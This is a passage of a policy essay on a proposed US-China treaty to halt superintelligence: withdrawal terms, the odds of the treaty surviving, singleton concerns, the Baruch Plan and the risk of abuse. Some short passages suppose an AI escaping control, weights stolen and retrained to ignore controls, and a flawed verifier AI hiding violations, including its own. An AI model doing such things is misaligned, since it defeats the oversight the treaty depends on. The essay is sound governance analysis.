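There are good reasons to doubt that these talks are leading to a treaty. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel include no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding) rather than arms control. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

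Beliefs about the danger may be a bigger obstacle than mistrust. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the model, a leader who expects to win and sees little danger prefers to race even with perfect verification.

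Others are more hopeful. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, reports that people involved on both sides had become more optimistic within a few months. It proposes that the November talks define a major risk, decide which incidents each country must report and how quickly, and set consequences for failing to report. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, calls the incident channel a good first step but says it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

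Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause if those signs appeared. A sceptical government would be committing to less than it would under a halt, because the restrictions would apply only if the danger became visible. But the plan depends on the signs appearing early enough and on both governments interpreting them the same way.

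Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and transparency and work up to the full agreement in stages, so the September deal is consistent with their plan. The incident channel might help most by changing governments' estimates of the danger. A credible report that a rival's AI had escaped control would give a government reason to raise its estimate, and in the model, mutual restraint becomes stable once that estimate is above 9%. The talks so far suggest that the two governments will discuss AI risks, but not that either would accept a limit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

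### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft has no end date. A Party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it gave up its AI chips. The NPT, by comparison, requires three months' notice and does not make a departing state surrender its nuclear material.

A million H100-equivalents could finish the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run of the earlier example in 29 days, so the notice period would protect other states only if the chips stayed under inspection or left the country during it. The duty to surrender chips therefore matters more than the notice period, but it does the most harm to governments that leave in good faith. A government that found the treaty too expensive would lose the chips that ran its hospitals' software and its companies' chatbots, while one that intended to build superintelligence would refuse to hand them over and accept the risk of sanctions or attack.

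The condition would also make governments more cautious about joining. If the United States left while the Council still had only its two founding members, it would surrender most of the world's AI computing capacity to a body led by China.

### How long arms control treaties last

The main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted 15 to 31 years each. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in force from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, the INF Treaty from 1988 to 2019, START I from 1994 to 2009 and New START from 2011 to 2026. Together they were in force for 91 years and all four ended, a rate of about 4.4% a year. At that rate, a treaty has about a 1% chance of lasting a century.

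That rate is probably too pessimistic for the MIRI draft, because START I and New START had fixed terms and the sample leaves out agreements still in force. But the sample covers the closest precedents for a treaty that depends on two rival powers, either of which can end it.

The NPT has done much better. It took effect in 1970, its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea, out of about 191 states, has announced its withdrawal. One departure in 56 years is a rate of about 1.8% a year. At that rate, the chance of a century without a departure would be about one in six.

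### What "indefinitely" would require

A treaty of indefinite duration has no expiry date, but this doesn't mean that it will last. If *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the risks of collapse in each year, given that the agreement has survived until then,

chance of surviving *n* years = (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *h*<sub>*n*</sub>).

With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. After 500 years it is less than 1%, and it continues to fall towards zero. Cutting the risk to 0.1% a year only delays this decline, so that the chance of survival falls to 37% after a thousand years.

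A treaty can have a real chance of lasting for ever only if the annual risk falls fast enough for all the future risks to add up to a finite number. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every 20 years. The total is about 0.01 × 20 / ln 2, or 0.29, and

chance of lasting for ever ≈ e<sup>−0.29</sup> ≈ 75%.

The treaty has a 76% chance of surviving its first century, and if it does, it is almost certain to survive after that.

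A falling annual risk does not ensure long-term survival if it falls too slowly. For example, a risk of 1 / (100 + *t*) after *t* years would start at 1% and fall to 0.5% after a century and 0.25% after three centuries. The sum of the annual risks would still grow without limit, so the chance of surviving *t* years, 100 / (100 + *t*), would tend to zero.

| Annual risk of collapse | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years | Lasts for ever |
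|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every 20 years | 87% | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| The same, plus a constant 0.1% | 85% | 68% | 45% | 0% |
| 1 / (100 + *t*) | 83% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 1%, doubling every 20 years | 75% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is probably the most realistic of the favourable cases. Wars, coups and reckless leaders are likely to leave some small risk that no institution can remove, and any constant risk, however small, pushes the treaty's chance of survival towards zero over time. Such a treaty could still last for centuries, which may be all governments need. If it collapsed, states might still avoid catastrophe by negotiating a replacement before anyone built a prohibited system. A hidden project could also succeed while the treaty was still in force.

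### What would raise or lower the risk

The agreement could become safer over time. Inspectors would learn how to detect cheating, chips hidden before the treaty would become outdated, and new chips with built-in controls would replace old ones. Companies would adapt their businesses to the rules, so fewer would lobby for repeal. Governments could also adjust the treaty without renegotiating it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change.

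Other pressures on the agreement would grow over time. As AI development required less compute, more people would be able to violate the agreement, and as methods improved, governments would believe they were giving up more valuable AI. A long period without a disaster might persuade voters that there had never been much danger.

Changes of leadership are a steadier risk. If there were a 4% chance in each American presidential term of the president withdrawing from the agreement, this alone would add about 1% a year to the risk. China's leaders change less often, but a new one could reverse policy with fewer domestic obstacles.

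Suspicion could also end the agreement even if every Party was complying, for example after a false alarm when tensions were already high. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project is about to succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### Buying time

A ban that is meant to be temporary has to last only until researchers know how to control superintelligence. If they have a constant chance *s* of succeeding each year, and the agreement has a constant risk *h* of collapsing, then

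chance that they succeed first ≈ *s* / (*s* + *h*).

If *s* is 3% and *h* is 1%, researchers succeed first about 75% of the time. If *h* is instead 4.4%, the figure from the treaties between Washington and Moscow, they succeed first only about 40% of the time. Nobody knows the value of *s*, and it is zero if the problem has no solution.

Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short. If *s* is 3%, researchers would have only a 14% chance of success within five years. Because experts disagree so much about how hard the problem is, they would prepare for a halt of decades, which leaders could shorten if research went well. Scher and colleagues add that even if alignment were easy, governments would probably need years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power.

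Some AI companies hope that AI will do the alignment research, which could make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to build until it is solved. Researchers would also have to trust the work of systems that might be misaligned.

### Conditions for lifting the ban

Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting restrictions open to debate. They suggest a long record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment, concentrated power and international stability.

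It would be hard to tell when the research record was good enough or the consensus was sound. Researchers would build that record on systems weaker than superintelligence, and their methods might fail on stronger ones. The ban would also keep them from training most of the systems they would want to test. The draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body authorise training runs above the main limit for safety evaluations.

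The United States and China would both have to agree before the Council could loosen the rules. This protects against lifting the ban too early, but it also lets one country block a project that the other considers safe. The other country's remaining legal option would be to withdraw, so a disagreement over whether the conditions had been met could end the treaty. That outcome would be more likely if only one country expected to benefit from resuming.

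### What would still need policing

The draft forbids Parties to develop superintelligence by any means, so governments would have to amend this central commitment before building even a controlled system. They would still need a permanent rule against uncontrolled systems, because a successful project would show that superintelligence was possible, and others might copy it without the safeguards. Someone could also steal the controlled system's weights and train it to ignore its controls, or order a controlled system to design an uncontrolled successor.

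Inspectors would therefore still have to track chips and training runs. They would also have to protect the weights of the permitted system, watch what its users asked it to do, and check after every update that people could still correct it. By then, violating the agreement might take far less compute than it does today, so human inspectors alone would probably struggle.

Controlled superintelligences might do much of the verification work. They could continuously examine the records of every declared data centre, which human inspectors can only sample, and search satellite images and sales data for signs of hidden ones. A system sealed inside a data centre could read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, which would make it easier to verify compliance without exposing the company's secrets. If these systems kept improving faster than the methods of evasion, the annual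 risk might fall quickly enough for the agreement to last.

But governments would have to be very sure that the systems were under control, since a flawed one could hide violations, including its own. The United States and China could each run a separate system and compare the results, but this would not help if both systems had the same flaw, as they might well if they were built with the same alignment methods. Each government would also have to trust that its rival's system was enforcing the treaty and not spying, or preparing an attack on the data centres it inspected.

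## Whether the regime would be a singleton in practice

An agreement that stopped every government from building a prohibited system, and kept doing so for centuries, would need great power behind it. Whoever held that power might in effect rule the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton is one way to test this fear.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

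All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but they do not have to be states. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a strong set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. The EA Forum describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

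Bostrom (2005) describes how a moral code could become a singleton without anyone founding a government. Followers of the code must treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. An AI treaty could spread similarly, because only its members could buy chips. But to be a singleton, the code must also prescribe enough to coordinate the whole of world society towards shared goals, and a ban on superintelligence leaves governments free to pursue almost any other goal.

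Even a perfectly enforced ban would solve only some of the coordination problems on Bostrom's list. It would prevent an arms race in superintelligence and stop one group from using the technology to dominate everyone else. Governments could still race to develop other weapons or claim the resources of space.

Three questions help to separate a singleton from an ordinary treaty body:

- Is there one final decision-maker?
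- How wide is its authority?
- Can anyone leave?

### Who would govern under the MIRI draft

The Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the technical body. Its first members, the United States and China, could also amend any part of the agreement by consensus, and their amendments would bind every Party. They would have to explain a proposed amendment to the other Parties, who could comment but not vote. The other Parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

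The earlier version, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, distributes power very differently.

| | Earlier version | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Approving a challenge inspection | A majority of the Council | Consensus |
| Keeping an emergency change to the compute limits after 30 days | A majority of the Council | Any Council member can block it |
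| Amending the text | Any Party can block it | Consensus of the Council |
| Role of other states | One vote each in a yearly conference that sets policy | No vote |

Under the earlier version, the United States or China could lose a vote on inspecting its own data centres, but the smallest member could stop both from rewriting the treaty. The MIRI draft reverses this. Scher and colleagues say their arrangement reflects the two countries' lead in AI, and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster.

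A larger Council would find it harder to act quickly by consensus. If each member has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal and they decide independently, two members reach consensus 81% of the time, five members 59% and fifteen members 21%. A larger Council would therefore need majority voting to get much done, which is the arrangement a great power is least likely to accept.

### Applying the three questions

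No other Party can overrule the United States and China when they agree, but the Council makes no new decisions when they disagree. The existing limits then stay in force, though neither country can use the Council to inspect or punish the other. Both also keep their own armed forces and verification programmes. Any Party may take a Protective Action without the Council's permission, so the Council does not control even the use of force to enforce the treaty.

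The Council's authority covers AI and the chips it runs on. It cannot tax other states, since its own members pay for the regular budget, and the draft forbids using Protective Actions to annex territory or change a government. But the draft defines AI broadly, to include any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and Scher and colleagues concede that this may wrongly include spellcheckers. As hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, control over chips will bring more influence over them. The Council could also widen its own mandate by amendment, because the revision procedure excludes no subject.

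A state may leave the agreement, but it must surrender its AI hardware and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. States that never joined would be in much the same position, so the ban would bind states outside the organisation too. The United States and China would be freer to leave in practice, because nobody could safely force either of them to give up its chips.

### A duopoly, or a singleton for AI?

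The draft looks most like a duopoly to a small country without nuclear weapons. Two foreign governments could change its obligations, inspect its data centres and cut off its chip supply, and it would have no vote on any of this.

The description fits Russia, France and India less well, because each has nuclear weapons and could refuse to join without much fear of invasion. Scher and colleagues expect such countries to bargain over membership, and leave the final make-up of the Council to those negotiations. If several of them won seats with vetoes, a small group of powers would govern the agreement and would probably act less often.

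The Council would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton even if its domain were AI alone instead of the whole planet. It would control the main features of that domain (chips, large training runs and research), but it could not prevent threats to its own supremacy, because either member could paralyse it with a veto or destroy it by leaving.

The regime could become a singleton if the two governments grew so dependent on each other that they always acted together. Joint licences for every chip might push them towards this, since neither could run its data centres without the other's consent. A shared superintelligence project after the ban could bring about the change more suddenly. Bostrom notes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop everyone else from catching up, and a single authorised project would have that lead from the start.

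### The argument that enforcement needs a singleton

If the MIRI draft would not create a singleton, it may be too weak to do its job. The argument for this has four steps:

1. One uncontrolled superintelligence could do irreversible harm, so the ban must hold everywhere for as long as anyone could build one.
2. The ban will hold only if someone can stop every violator, including the strongest states.
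3. Only an authority above the strongest states can reliably stop them.
4. An authority with that much power, held permanently, would be a singleton.

People who doubt that superintelligence is so dangerous will reject the argument's starting premise. The argument would also weaken if controlled systems could reliably contain an uncontrolled one, because a single violation would no longer be fatal and the ban could tolerate some failures.

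Governments may also obey without anyone being able to stop them. In the model of the previous section, a government that puts the danger above 9% has no reason to race while its rival holds back. The difficulty is that every capable government must go on seeing the danger. Suppose five states could build superintelligence, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of getting a leader reckless enough to try and strong enough to succeed. The chance that at least one does so is

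1 − 0.999<sup>5 × *years*</sup>,

which is about 10% over 20 years and 39% over a century. Self-restraint might therefore be good enough for a halt of a few decades, but it is a poor foundation for a permanent one.

The claim that only a superior can stop a great power is more disputable. Equals can sometimes restrain one another, especially if each has a physical means of stopping the other's project. The main disagreement is over whether such an arrangement can be reliable for centuries.

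The last step of the argument is mostly right. An authority able to shut down a data centre that the American or Chinese army was defending would need overwhelming military force, which it could also use for other purposes. To last permanently, it would also need the first of Bostrom's powers, the ability to defeat any attempt to overthrow it. Its legal mandate might cover only AI, but keeping to that mandate would depend on its own restraint or on checks built into its institutions.

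The argument is therefore fairly strong for a ban that must never fail, but much weaker for one that only has to keep the annual risk low while researchers work on control.

### Restraint without a superior

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that states have a choice besides anarchy, where nobody is in charge, and hierarchy, where someone is. In this alternative, which Deudney calls negarchy, members bind one another with shared institutions and divided powers so that none can dominate the rest or act entirely alone.

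Deudney's main example of a negarchy is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states shared a federal government but kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. The arrangement lasted more than 70 years, much longer than any nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow. It broke down when eleven states tried to leave and the federal government forced them back, becoming much stronger afterward. The example shows that a negarchy can last for generations, but that a serious attempt to leave may end in collapse or hierarchy.

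The United States and China could build something similar for AI. Each could keep inspectors in the other's data centres and hold a key that the other's chips needed. They could also place some of their largest clusters in third countries. Each could then interrupt the other's training runs without a world authority over both. The MIRI draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve every declared training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on site, but includes shared keys and third-country clusters only as options. Without those, an inspector could refuse approval but could not physically stop a run, so the two countries would restrain each other mainly through inspection, surveillance and the threat of force.

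Distributed verification also reduces the need for a central authority. If the United States and China each ran their own checks, neither would have to trust an international inspectorate's verdict. These checks could reveal a violation without a singleton, but someone would still have to stop the violation.

The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the American and Soviet arms talks that began in 1969 as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. The two countries cooperated without any authority above them, but each could still deter a rival that cheated. An AI treaty might not leave its parties that protection, in which case mutual restraint would have to work much better than it did then.

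### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up to an international system of control. The idea came from a report by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone would fail, so it recommended an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The Authority would have spread its plants across several countries so that no one state could seize them all if the system collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

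According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added enforcement. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Baruch estimated that a state could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, and thought this left too little time for debate. In the earlier AI example, a government that seized a million H100s would need only 29 days.

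On atomic matters, Baruch's Authority would have come closer to a singleton than the MIRI draft's Council would. Only the Authority would have been allowed to do dangerous work, so any such work by a state would have been an obvious violation, which would have made inspection simpler. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy, but he hoped from the outset that this narrow mandate would grow. He said in the speech that he hoped success would lead to control of biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps to the end of war.

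Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. "The veto should be retained in any circumstances," Gromyko said, according to the Press's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946). In February 1947 he told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and aimed at a monopoly for one country (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947).

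The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan gave the Soviet Union grounds for suspicion. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it would have had to reveal its uranium resources first, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process without losing much. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

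Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even without the demand about the veto, for several other reasons. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and, by mid-1946, were negotiating largely for propaganda. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without any outside control.

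The veto may not have mattered much in practice either. Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was war. A vote to punish the Soviet Union would not have given anyone a safe way to do it. Similarly, if negotiators removed the American and Chinese vetoes from the MIRI draft, the Council could find either country guilty but still could not force it to stop.

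China might object to an AI council that decides by majority vote, much as the Soviet Union distrusted the United Nations in 1946, when most members leaned towards Washington. An earlier version of the draft gave the United States, Britain and France three of the five permanent seats. A two-member Council with vetoes avoids this objection. It also suits a world with two leading AI powers better than Baruch's plan suited a world with one atomic power.

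Other differences make an agreement on AI harder than one on nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development, that AI is already valuable throughout the economy, and that verification is more difficult. Governments in 1946 had also just seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, while AI negotiators may have no comparable example before it is too late.

Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The history supports this, since governments created the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency eleven years after rejecting Baruch's Authority. But nine states now have nuclear weapons, and a partial regime that let nine states build uncontrolled superintelligences would have failed completely.

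### The vulnerable world hypothesis

AI is one case of a more general worry. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would rediscover it. Governments would have to confiscate common materials and watch everyone closely, and many cities might still be destroyed. In reality the material for a bomb is hard to produce, which Bostrom considers luck.

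The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
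- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

An AI treaty would at first address the lack of global coordination, because only governments and large companies can assemble 100,000 chips. If compute requirements fell until a home computer could do a dangerous training run, the treaty would also have to deal with individuals. Inspecting data centres would no longer work, and governments would have to choose between monitoring private computers and accepting the risk.

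Bostrom thinks that full protection against inventions of this kind would need constant worldwide surveillance, and that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. More targeted measures can give partial protection. For example, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. The MIRI draft treats chips similarly by moving small clusters into monitored sites. This works only while the computers left in people's homes are too weak to be dangerous. The draft's research restrictions are meant to keep them that way, so the restrictions may be an alternative to much wider surveillance.

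The vulnerable world hypothesis supports a singleton more strongly than the danger of AI does alone. A treaty on chips would do nothing about an easily made biological weapon, and a body able to prevent every such disaster would need authority over many technologies and much of daily life. But Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. According to a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he considers the case for surveillance and global governance about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

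### The fear of permanent authoritarian rule

Bostrom gives the main objection to a singleton in the 2005 note. Other states can invade a tyrannical state, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live, but nobody would be outside a tyrannical singleton to do any of these things. With good enough surveillance and control over people's minds, it might stay in power forever.

The MIRI draft would create tools that such a regime could use, though it would not create the regime itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. A government might refuse chips to an opposition newspaper or question a scientist for political reasons. The technical body would also give the United States and China everything it learned about other countries' AI projects. The earlier version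 would have had the body keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

How much of this danger is worth accepting depends on what the authority prevents. Let *e* be the reduction in the chance of extinction and *a* the added chance of permanent tyranny. The authority does more good than harm if

*e* × (harm of extinction) > *a* × (harm of tyranny).

Suppose the regime lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 2% but adds a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. It is then worthwhile only if tyranny is less than 1.6 times as bad as extinction. If it adds a 10% chance of tyranny instead, tyranny must be less than 0.8 times as bad. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and people disagree about which outcome is worse.

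Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race is more likely to lead to tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to set up better institutions first. They add that many of the powers involved are not new, since the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, controls sensitive exports and restricts nuclear research.

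The reply is persuasive when the treaty is compared with a race that somebody wins. It matters less if Scher and colleagues are right that control would probably fail, since the makers of a superintelligence would then rule nobody. The reply also doesn't compare the treaty with milder agreements, which might use less intrusive powers to prevent a race. The existence of some of the treaty's powers today is weak reassurance, because governments have abused them before and the treaty would add to them.

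A halt might also only postpone the concentration of power. If the United States and China later built a controlled superintelligence together, the few officials directing the project could have as much power as the company executives in the example. Bostrom argues that a singleton formed before anyone gains a decisive technology might share the benefits more fairly. That would depend on governments agreeing how to share control before the project began, while other countries still had bargaining power.

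### Limiting the authority's power

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow authority, multilateral controls and transparency as protection against abuse. Their draft could go further on all three.

Negotiators could separate the power to adjust technical limits from the power to change the agreement's purpose. The Council needs to lower a FLOP limit quickly when training methods improve, but it has no urgent need to extend its mandate to another subject or weaken the right to withdraw. Those changes could require the consent of every Party, as in the earlier version. A single state might then block a useful change, so it might be better to require a large majority that includes most small states.

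Dividing the keys to chips among several governments would do little to protect people whom all those governments wanted to silence. Giving some keys to states with different interests would help, but each additional required approval would also slow legitimate shutdowns.

The draft's largest gap is its lack of independent review. The Council would judge whether a Protective Action was justified, even when one of its own members had carried it out. A court with judges from outside the Council could examine such actions and hear complaints from researchers and companies. It could not force the United States or China to obey, but a public finding against either country would make it harder for that country to present an abuse as enforcement.

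The draft would require parties to give asylum or similar protection to whistleblowers and their families, and contracts could not forbid people to report violations. These rules cover people who expose prohibited AI work, but negotiators could extend them to people who expose misuse of the treaty itself, such as an inspector passing on trade secrets or an official refusing chips to political opponents.
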